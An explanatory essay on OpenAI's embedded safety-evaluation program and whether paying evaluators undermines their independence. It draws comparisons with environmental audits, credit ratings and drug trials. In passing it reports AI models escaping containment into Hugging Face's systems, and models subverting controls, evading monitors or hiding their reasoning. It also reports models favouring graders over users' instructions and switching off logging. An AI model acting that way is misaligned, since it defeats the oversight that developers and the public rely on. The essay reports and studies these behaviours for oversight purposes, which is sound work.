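# Payment, compute credits and evaluator independence in OpenAI's embedded assessment program

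## OpenAI's embedded evaluation program and its four evaluators

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that staff from four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess the safety of its AI models from inside the company. OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire for the work, while METR and Transluce take no cash but may accept credits to use OpenAI's models or hardware for free. TechCrunch reported these arrangements the same day in *OpenAI will embed Apollo researchers to investigate AI subversion*.

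The split fits a policy OpenAI published a year earlier. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI says it offers all outside assessors compensation through direct payment, subsidized use of its models, or both. It says that some decline on principle and that no payment depends on the result of an assessment. If the same policy applies to the embedded program, the four evaluators' arrangements differ because of what each was willing to accept, not because OpenAI singled out two of them for payment.

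### Outside and embedded evaluation

An outside evaluation is a test of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer. Developers arrange these tests largely to check their own safety claims, such as the claim that a model gives a novice little help toward making a biological weapon. OpenAI has arranged them since it launched GPT-4 in 2023 and distinguishes three forms. In the first, outside teams run their own tests on a model. In the second, they review the tests that OpenAI ran. In the third, specialists in a field such as biology try realistic tasks and score how much the model helped. For GPT-5, some teams received early checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through its development. Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

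Reviewing the developer's own tests makes sense where outsiders could not repeat them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do. Few organizations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure for such an experiment. OpenAI therefore showed assessors its methods and results over several weeks, adopted some of their recommendations, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

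Until recently, outside teams often tested the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes three weaknesses of this practice. First, a model can do serious harm before release, while the company's own staff are using it, for instance by running copies of itself without authorization or by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk lies in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs and how staff respond to a warning. Testing the model alone does not assess these procedures. Third, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

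An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can examine models during training and internal use, along with the records and monitoring systems around them. Apollo had a stake in making this case, since by late September it was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about timing still holds, because a test of the final model comes too late to prevent harm the model did months earlier.

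### From the Hugging Face incident to the announcement

The events that led to the program began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped the environment meant to contain them and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the breach. Apollo says that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. As details came out, public worry about catastrophic risks from AI grew, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic said it would also bring in embedded evaluators.

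Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed on 12 September with a vow that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). He also promised them desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found. Within days Anthropic named its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, put Anthropic's payments to Accenture at $1 billion or more over five years. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, neither of which exists yet.

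OpenAI's next statement, on 22 September, was vaguer than Altman's. The company said that outside groups would assess models during training as well as before launch, and that it might bring evaluators into its offices for the most sensitive work, as it had before. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, among others, but as Constantin pointed out, it named no partner and set no terms of access. On the same day it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. The principles give OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

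OpenAI named the evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Redwood Research was not among them. OpenAI presented the program as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds it plausible that the program satisfies the Accord, but reads the omission of the pledge as a retreat from a much stronger promise. Judgments of the program therefore depend heavily on which of the two commitments critics hold OpenAI to. Many AI safety researchers hold it to the pledge and find that it falls short, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

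### The four assignments

The table gives the basic facts about each evaluator. "Not found" marks details not found in the announcements and press coverage, though they may be public elsewhere.

| Evaluator | Legal form | Task | Length and start | Team size | Reported compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Company | Find out whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; start date not found | Six | Cash |
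| Goodfire | Company | Analyze the internal workings of models during training | Not found | Not found | Cash |
| METR | Nonprofit | Look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring again | Not found | Not found | No cash; may accept credits |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Not found | No cash; may accept credits |

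Apollo's legal form is the least certain entry. A recruitment listing under the name "Apollo Research AI Ltd" describes Apollo Research as a company, but that name may belong only to its British arm.

Apollo's subject is subversion: attempts by a model to defeat the mechanisms that keep it, or the models that come after it, under control. OpenAI's post, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, breaks the work into four claims for Apollo to test:

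1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

OpenAI would like all four claims to be true, and the first three are negative claims. One clear case of subversion by a model in internal use would refute the third, but four months without such a case would support it only to the extent that Apollo had seen enough of the records to find one. The fourth claim matters to the others because a search that relies on reading a model's reasoning will miss any attempt that leaves no trace there.

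For the first stage of this work, OpenAI will give Apollo selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, as well as training data, evaluation results, records of its changes to training, and behavior that its monitoring systems flagged. Apollo can also talk to researchers who know the background. It plans two public reports, one on the incentives that training creates and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

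Apollo Research and OpenAI have worked together before. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work in which they stress-tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme. They also showed that during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, models increasingly favor the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leadership.

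METR's assignment concerns the same stage. It will look for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that goes against what the developer intended, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. This includes failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample checkpoints, recorded attempts at tasks and monitoring records from that run. According to OpenAI's post, METR sets the priorities within the selected run and the agreed limits on access and resources. METR does not decide the scope alone, and problems in other training runs would fall outside the assessment.

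METR is also due to test OpenAI's monitoring systems, as it did shortly before the announcement. Some of this was apparently still unsettled in mid-November. According to the post, OpenAI and METR "intend to conduct" the two assessments, and their agreement on the monitoring test was only preliminary.

Transluce's staff will work on site to review OpenAI's existing post-training alignment evaluations, which the company runs after the later stages of training to see whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or games its rewards. The task resembles the review of gpt-oss, but Transluce will have much more material. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists a handful of models, at least one of which only OpenAI uses, along with raw chains of thought, selected non-public evaluations, many transcripts of earlier runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases,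 which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. A weak evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe, so a fault that Transluce finds in one of these tests could cast doubt on the safety of every model that passed it.

Some accounts give Transluce's start date as December 2026 and others as 2027. According to Transluce's announcement, the six-week pilot starts in early December. The later date probably refers to a fuller assessment, with broader and deeper access, that Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out in early 2027.

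Goodfire's role differs from those of the other three evaluators. The company works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own software platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. OpenAI says the findings are primarily for its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which is a fair description. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less than an assessment written for them would.

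Goodfire's other ties to the industry further complicate its position as a paid assessor of OpenAI. The startup's investors include Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. Altman and other OpenAI leaders also spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while their staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, but Goodfire reportedly turned the company down.

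### Terms that remain unpublished

OpenAI and the evaluators have not published the contracts, the fees that Apollo and Goodfire receive, or the size of any credits for METR and Transluce. They also have not explained how they set the fees, whether Goodfire's fee covers its platform as well as its researchers' time, or whether an evaluator could use credits for research outside the program. Transluce's announcement mentions only compute, devices and workspace that OpenAI supplies for the pilot, so it is unclear whether Transluce will take any credits.

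Six people working full time for four months come to two person-years of labor. Without knowing the fee, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is covering the cost of that labor or paying well above it. They also can't tell how much Apollo depends on the money without seeing its accounts.

OpenAI's standard terms may explain part of the silence. In 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements for testing models before release, which define confidential information to include "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". Under such a clause, an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. The embedded agreements evidently allow more disclosure on some points, since Transluce has publicly described its access and compensation, and Apollo Research obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. It is unknown whether that right covers the amount Apollo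 is paid. OpenAI and Transluce have yet to finalize the details of Transluce's fuller assessment in 2027.

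## What it means for an evaluator to be independent

An evaluator is independent in fact when neither its interests nor its ties to a company influence its judgment of that company's models. It is independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no reason to suspect such influence. The distinction comes from auditing, where the profession's international code of ethics, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, requires both. Outsiders can learn something about an evaluator's independence in appearance from knowing whether OpenAI pays it, but much less about its independence in fact.

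Suppose a company pays an evaluator to find out whether a new model deceives users. The evaluator finds deception in one conversation out of 20 and publishes that figure, although the company had hoped for a lower one. The fee did not affect its judgment, but readers who know about it have reason to wonder whether it did. Now suppose another evaluator tests the same model for free and finds the same rate. It hopes the company will invite it back, so it writes only that the model was "occasionally inconsistent". A reader who looked only for payments would trust this report, even though the evaluator weakened its finding because it wanted more work.

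Nobody can observe independence in fact directly, because it depends on what the evaluator would have concluded without its tie to the company. A correct report doesn't prove independence. If the model had never deceived anyone, an evaluator eager to please would have reported the same good news as an impartial one. An unfavorable finding is better evidence, since the evaluator had something to lose by publishing it. Rules on independence mostly deal with contracts, shareholdings and job histories, because outsiders can check these much more easily than states of mind.

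Independence is also separate from competence, honesty and accuracy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits on METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The two groups had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. These limits could have led to errors even if neither group had any tie to OpenAI. An evaluator can also be honest without being independent. After months of good relations with a company's researchers, an evaluator may sincerely read an ambiguous transcript in their favor. Competence and independence can even conflict, since some of the people best able to search a training run for problems learned how at an AI company.

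### Five threats from the accountants' code

The accountants' code lists five kinds of threat to an auditor's independence. They carry over to AI evaluation with little change.

| Threat | How it works | Example from AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | The evaluator stands to gain or lose from the result | An evaluator discusses a job with the company whose model it is testing |
| Self-review | The evaluator judges work that it did or helped with | A firm debugs a training run, then assesses whether the run produced a safe model |
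| Advocacy | The evaluator promotes the company's position | An evaluator assures legislators that a model is safe while still testing it |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic | An evaluator accepts an explanation from a researcher at the next desk without checking it |
| Intimidation | The company puts pressure on the evaluator, or the evaluator believes it will | A company hints that a critical report would end the evaluator's access |

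Under the code, a fee from the audited company is itself a self-interest threat, and it can become an intimidation threat if the company might take its business elsewhere. Auditors may still accept the fee, but they must judge whether a reasonable and informed third party would find the threat acceptable. If not, they must reduce the threat or give up the work. The code bans some arrangements, including audit fees that depend on the result.

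Several of these threats would remain in OpenAI's program even if the evaluators were unpaid. Goodfire is helping to debug the training runs it assesses, so its assignment involves self-review. Apollo faces a milder form of the same threat because of its earlier joint work with OpenAI. If it now found a flaw in the anti-scheming methods it stress-tested then, it would have to report that it had missed the flaw.

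Familiarity is harder to avoid, because embedding puts evaluators close to the company's staff. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, which would catch more changes in a company's models and practices but would also give evaluators and staff longer to form relationships. They suggest contractual cooling-off periods for evaluators, but to protect the company's intellectual property rather than the evaluator's independence.

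### AEF-1 and the conditions for embedded work

AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and comes with a checklist. Under section 2.2, the company whose system is being evaluated must not have organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Under section 2.3, evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 covers disclosure of conflicts relevant to a particular evaluation, such as a competitor's stake in the evaluator. It includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation team also works for the company or a direct competitor.

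These clauses deal with control and disclosure, and none of them forbids a fee in itself. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that they handle control and disclosure badly. The employment question covers only current employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

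Bak-Coleman gives cases where this gap mattered. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with the company about a job, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. METR seems to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's link leads to the disclosures in METR's report. In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the earlier job.

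Section 2.2 applies only to the company under evaluation, so a competitor could control the evaluator without violating it. Bak-Coleman points to Goodfire, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could keep assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Two American heart associations have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

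Bak-Coleman's earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a wider set of ties. Many of the forum's twelve members belong to a network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. People also move between these groups, the charities that fund them and the AI companies. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the organizations Bak-Coleman examines, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

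Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 gives a veneer of independence to evaluations that the industry has already captured. The evidence supports a narrower complaint, that evaluators have ties a better checklist would reveal. It includes no case in which an evaluator changed a finding because of such a tie. The complaint is still serious for independence in appearance, especially because the organizations that must follow the standard belong to the forum that wrote it. A question about jobs in the past four years would be easy to add to the checklist.

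In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out further conditions, specific to embedded work, in an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce. The signatories ask frontier AI companies, those that build the most advanced models, to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. They also want evaluators to keep full editorial control and be free to publish their findings and evidence. Companies could ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

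The letter also says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, which also rules out control by a competitor. It adds that companies should not retaliate against an evaluator for unflattering conclusions, and that the evaluator should have reason to expect its funding to continue after such conclusions.

The signatories cite AEF-1 as an example of how to codify such terms and say that much more work is needed. Steinhardt signed in a personal capacity, and within two months Transluce accepted less access for its own pilot than the letter asks for. Transluce disclosed the shortfall and plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1 in its final report. Disclosure lets readers discount the results, but it doesn't give the evaluator more to examine.

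### Whether to take the company's money

The letter allows a company to pay its evaluators, but its signatories object to payment that depends on the findings and to "other significant commercial business" between the two sides. The second objection is hard to apply to Goodfire because its assignment resembles contract work, which makes the evaluation hard to separate from other business.

Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry, which requires fair compensation for evaluators. Apollo presents this as its current arrangement and allows that other mechanisms may become promising later. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it bars anyone with a financial interest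 in an organization from working on that organization's evaluation. It also turns down separate grants and investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Transluce may take money from AI developers too, but on different terms. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit must disclose when an evaluation is paid and require the developer to do the same. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, on 3 November 2026. It may accept compute credits if it discloses them in the research that uses them. It rejects any funding that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it holds no equity in AI developers. Staff members may not evaluate a developer's systems if they, a spouse or a dependent have a significant financial interest in that developer.

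Transluce also publishes each year the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 it received nothing from the companies themselves, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, gave 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees gave another 6%, all from their personal holdings. These donations are weak evidence of influence because they were unrestricted and came from individuals rather than the companies. But an informed outsider would want to know about them, and someone told only that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI would not learn about them.

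The policy's definitions leave some ties out of that percentage. A donor counts as a developer's employee only if they worked there at the time of the gift, so a donation from someone who had just left with a large shareholding would not count. Compute credits would not count either, because the policy defines funding as money.

Apollo and Transluce agree that a fee need not disqualify an evaluator, and both keep staff off evaluations in which they have a financial interest. Transluce's policy doesn't explicitly prohibit pay that depends on the findings, though its ban on editorial control by funders has a similar aim. The main difference is that Apollo will take a developer's money only under a contract for evaluation, while Transluce may also accept a donation if it discloses it.

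A contract, unlike a donation, shows what the company is buying. But an evaluator that depends on contracts loses income whenever a client leaves, while one with enough donations from other people can keep operating without the company's goodwill. Judging whether payment biases findings requires evidence from older industries, and neither Apollo nor Transluce offers any in these documents.

Apollo Research's later criteria for embedded work are less about money. In the introduction to *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, Apollo warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo calls the principles a minimal starting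 point and says that many of them build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries.

Testing a company's stated claims can partly protect an evaluator's independence. Once a company has said publicly that its models never attempted subversion during internal use, an evaluator who finds an attempt can do little to soften the result. The protection is weaker if the company writes the claims itself, because it can make them narrow enough to pass the test.

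### Independence as a matter of degree

Under these rules, independence is a matter of degree. The forum's letter calls for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent", and the accountants' code requires auditors to reduce threats to their independence to an acceptable level. A fee that makes up 2% of an evaluator's revenue gives the company less influence than one that makes up 60%, and a sum paid in advance gives it less than one it can withhold. Disclosure also matters, because outsiders can't take a tie to the company into account if they don't know about it.

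An evaluator can also have several ties to the same company, and a weak tie doesn't offset a strong one. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI approves the staff members who take part, whom it can screen for conflicts of interest, and decides whether they get any further access they request. Apollo takes a fee and has negotiated the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce ranks ahead on payment alone, but that is little help in judging which of them could publish bad news at less risk to itself. Giving up one tie can also strengthen another, since an evaluator that refuses cash may come to rely more on credits, or on donors with interests of their own.

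In OpenAI's program, evaluators can depend on the company in five ways:

- Cash pays salaries, so an evaluator may fear losing it.
- Compute credits can have the same effect if the evaluator needs them for its other research.
- The prospect of further work gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.
- Control of access lets OpenAI limit what an evaluator can find out, whatever the evaluator's motives.
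- Control of publication lets OpenAI limit what the public learns.

Controls on access and publication can do harm even if the evaluator is unbiased. An evaluator that forms its own judgments may still have to work from a partial record, and readers may see only part of what it concludes.

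## Cash payment from the company being evaluated

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire undisclosed fees for different kinds of work. Apollo will report to the public on whether models attempt subversion, while Goodfire will monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff.

Apollo Research has assessed OpenAI's models several times before. Its evaluations page, *Scheming research*, lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo tested that model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with pre-release checkpoints and other recent OpenAI models. It had also tested the earlier models o1 and o3. It is unclear which of these assessments OpenAI paid for.

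Besides its evaluation work, Apollo has a team that builds monitors for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software (Apollo Research, *Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). The monitors check for failures such as an agent leaking secrets or acting beyond its instructions. There is no public evidence that OpenAI buys monitoring tools from Apollo. If it did, the purchase might count as the "other significant commercial business" that the signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter object to.

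### What OpenAI has said about paying assessors

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed AI companies about their safety practices. It asked whether they had commissioned tests from independent organizations, meaning ones with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI answered yes and named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the outside testers of o3. In the same answer, it said it had paid private consultants "in some instances" but had not made payment conditional on their findings.

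A fee is a financial tie in any ordinary sense, so OpenAI seems to have treated paid testers as independent as long as their fee did not depend on the result. That is a looser test than the one in the question. OpenAI did not say in its answer whether any of the three organizations it named were among the paid consultants.

By November 2025, OpenAI was offering payment to every outside assessor. It said it did so because it wanted the field of outside assessment to be "well-funded and sustainable".

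OpenAI promised that no payment depends on the results, which rules out paying a bonus for a clean report or refusing to pay for a damaging one. It did not say whether an evaluator's past findings affect its chances of further work. If an evaluator published a damaging report, OpenAI could pay the full fee and never hire it again without breaking that promise.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with the policy read like terms for buying a service. They call the evaluator the "Supplier" and its findings "Supplier Work Product". Under one clause, the supplier either keeps the right to use its work for research and education or receives that right back from OpenAI through a license. The second option implies that OpenAI owns the work under some of these agreements. The wording may come from a standard purchasing contract, and the agreements for embedded work could differ. Still, the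 excerpts give outsiders reason to wonder whom the evaluator works for.

### The argument from payment

The case against letting a company pay its own evaluator rests on four premises:

1. The company chooses the evaluator.
2. The company pays the evaluator.
3. The evaluator wants the company to choose it again.
4. The evaluator's findings involve judgment, which can lean toward the company without anyone lying.

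If all four are true, an evaluator has a motive to favor the company and can do so without getting caught. This supports the prediction that evaluators the company pays will, on average, judge it somewhat more favorably, though any particular evaluator may not act on the motive.

OpenAI chose its evaluators and, as Mowshowitz points out, nobody forced it to set up the program. The power to choose matters most if a company can tell in advance which evaluators will go easy on it and prefers them. OpenAI's choices don't clearly fit that pattern. Of the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face breach, it chose METR but not Redwood Research, so having investigated OpenAI's failures did not by itself rule an evaluator out. A company that wants the public to believe its safety claims also has some reason to pick an evaluator known to be strict. Mowshowitz, who is critical of the program's terms,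 calls all four evaluators "good picks".

Cash payment adds to the influence OpenAI already has from choosing its evaluators. Skilled work has to be funded, as defenders of such payments usually point out, and refusing all company money can make an evaluation worse if the evaluator then has too few people to read the transcripts. But the money doesn't have to come from the company being evaluated. Donors, governments or a central fund could in principle provide it, although no central fund for embedded evaluation exists yet. For now, an evaluator that turns down OpenAI's money must find a donor or do less work.

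A second reply is that the company can fix the fee in advance. An evaluator with a signed contract for a fixed sum gains nothing within that contract by softening its report. Early payment protects the evaluator further, because the company can't then delay the money while the two sides argue over a draft. The timing of OpenAI's payments to Apollo is not public, and neither is the split of the fee between the two stages of Apollo's assessment. A fixed fee also doesn't stop an evaluator from softening its report to win later contracts, so the argument depends heavily on how much the evaluator wants them.

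Apollo has obvious reasons to want more work from OpenAI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and Apollo recruits researchers to evaluate those models in partnership with the developers. If OpenAI dropped it, Apollo's loss would depend more on its profit than on the fee. Suppose an evaluator charges $1 million for an assessment that costs it $900,000, and believes a harsh report would cut its chance of getting the next contract from 80% to 50%. Its expected loss from writing a harsh report is 30% of the $100,000 profit, or $30,000. If the assessment cost only $500,000, the expected loss would be $150,000.

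These figures are invented, and they assume the evaluator could quickly move its staff to other paid work. If it had to keep paying idle staff, it would lose much more. The calculation still shows why a fee that just covers costs threatens independence less than a generous one does.

Apollo's assignment leaves plenty of room for judgment. To test whether strong evaluations elicit subversion, its researchers must decide what counts as a strong evaluation, what counts as subversion, and when they have tried hard enough to elicit it. Suppose they search a large set of internal transcripts and find 12 in which a model switched off a logging tool. The model may have been hiding something or clearing up an error message. One honest researcher could report 12 possible attempts at subversion, while another could report no confirmed ones. Counting how many programming tasks a model completes requires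 less judgment, though someone still has to choose the tasks.

Evaluators can also be biased toward finding problems. Many entered the field because they worry about catastrophic risks from AI, and some of their donors share the worry. An evaluator that depends on such donors may be more likely to see subversion in the 12 transcripts. Refusing the company's cash removes one source of bias but doesn't make an evaluator neutral.

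The remaining reply is that reputation keeps evaluators honest. Outsiders have little reason to read a report by an evaluator known for flattering its clients, so the report brings the company little credit. An evaluator that misses a serious problem may lose its other clients too. Reputation works best as a check when outsiders can find out that a report was wrong. They may learn of a mistake if a model later causes a public incident, as happened with Hugging Face. They are much less likely to learn that an evaluator read an ambiguous transcript generously, because the transcript stays inside the company.

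The premises are plausible, and the replies weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Nobody seems to have measured how much payment changes AI evaluators' findings, but researchers have studied its effect in other fields.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on the subject comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, conducted with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to it and left 240 under the old one.

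Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in smoke. Independent engineers who took their own measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up numbers to keep plants out of trouble.

The researchers changed several things at once for the other plants. The table compares both systems with OpenAI's arrangement for its paid evaluators.

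| | Old system | New system | OpenAI's paid evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | OpenAI |
| How the fee works | Plant and auditor negotiate it | Fixed in advance; in the second year, accuracy also affected pay | Amount not public; OpenAI says it never depends on results |
| Who repeats the measurements | Nobody, as a rule | Independent engineers, for a random sample | Nobody, as far as is public |

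Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants responded by reducing their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time became more truthful only at the plants in the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest or capable auditors.

The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements (back-checks) together. Each could have helped. Random assignment meant that an auditor could no longer win a plant's business by being lenient. Central payment meant that the plant could not withhold the fee, and back-checks made it more likely that somebody would catch a false reading. The central fee was also meant to cover the cost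 of a proper audit, while plants in the old market often paid less than that. Some auditors in the old market may have reported false numbers partly because they weren't paid enough to take real readings.

The effect of tying pay to accuracy is slightly easier to examine, because the researchers added this incentive only in the second year. But they added it for the whole treatment group, so any change between the two years could also reflect growing experience with the back-checks.

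The trial would have needed more groups to separate the effects of the package's parts, including one in which plants chose their auditors but a central pool paid them. That group would have been the closest match to METR and Transluce, which OpenAI chose but does not pay in cash. The trial is strong evidence that the whole package works, but it does not directly show whether declining a fee is enough when the company still chooses the evaluator.

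Gujarat's audits resemble OpenAI's program in that the company being evaluated picks and pays the evaluator. The state could take away auditors' certification for lying, but this did not keep them honest. However, the plants were buying a cheap, routine service that the law required, and few people outside the regulator would read the result. Apollo publishes under its own name for readers who follow its work closely. Because of these differences, the gap between 7% and 59% is not an estimate of how far Apollo's findings might be from the truth.

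Back-checks would be harder to arrange for AI than for pollution, where an engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant. A second team could rerun Apollo's tests on the same checkpoints, but it would have to make its own judgments about ambiguous transcripts. A disagreement would not prove that either team was biased, but it would show how much the findings depend on who makes them.

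### Standard and Poor's and the bond issuers

Credit ratings involve more judgment than smoke readings. A rating agency gives its opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating usually lets the borrower pay less interest. The large American agencies originally made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's did the same in 1974.

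For about four years, issuers paid one agency while investors paid the other, and both rated many of the same bonds. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) studied the effect of payment by comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after Standard and Poor's changed its policy. Using Moody's as a benchmark helps rule out the effects of changes that affected both agencies, such as a recession that made all borrowers riskier.

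Standard and Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's on average while investors were paying it. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was confined to bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because the agency could expect larger fees or because the issuer's credit was weaker. An agency trying to please profitable customers would produce this pattern, while a general change in its methods would not obviously do so.

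This study comes closer than the Gujarat trial to isolating the effect of who pays, because nobody introduced back-checks or random assignment at the same time. But it was not an experiment, since Standard and Poor's chose when to make the change, and it was the only agency to do so during the period the researchers compared. Issuers also gained more influence over the agency in general once it charged them, since a customer can refuse to buy.

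The higher ratings may also have been accurate. Issuers may have shared more private information with an agency they were paying, and some of it may have justified a better rating. Standard and Poor's may also have been too harsh before 1974. The comparison with Moody's shows that Standard and Poor's ratings moved toward those of an agency that issuers already paid, but it can't show which ratings were right.

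The lesson for AI is that payment can shift expert judgment slightly in many cases without any single rating looking scandalous. Rating agencies had many customers and a valuable reputation, which should have made them less dependent on any one issuer than Apollo is on OpenAI. But a bond issuer gained directly from each step up the rating scale, while a slightly more favorable report from Apollo would be worth less to OpenAI unless a regulator or customer acted on it.

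The study also suggests a way to look for bias in AI evaluation, which is to have a paid evaluator and an unpaid one assess the same model for the same behavior many times and see whether their findings consistently differ. OpenAI's program will not allow this comparison because OpenAI has given its four evaluators different tasks.

### Industry funding of drug and device studies

There is far more data from medicine. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether studies sponsored by manufacturers favor their sponsors' products. The 2017 edition of the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding.

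The main results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means that industry-sponsored studies were as likely as other studies to show a given feature.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favor the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favor the sponsor's product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favor the sponsor's product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
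| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the studies with other funding had favorable conclusions, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that about two thirds of the industry-sponsored ones did. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way.

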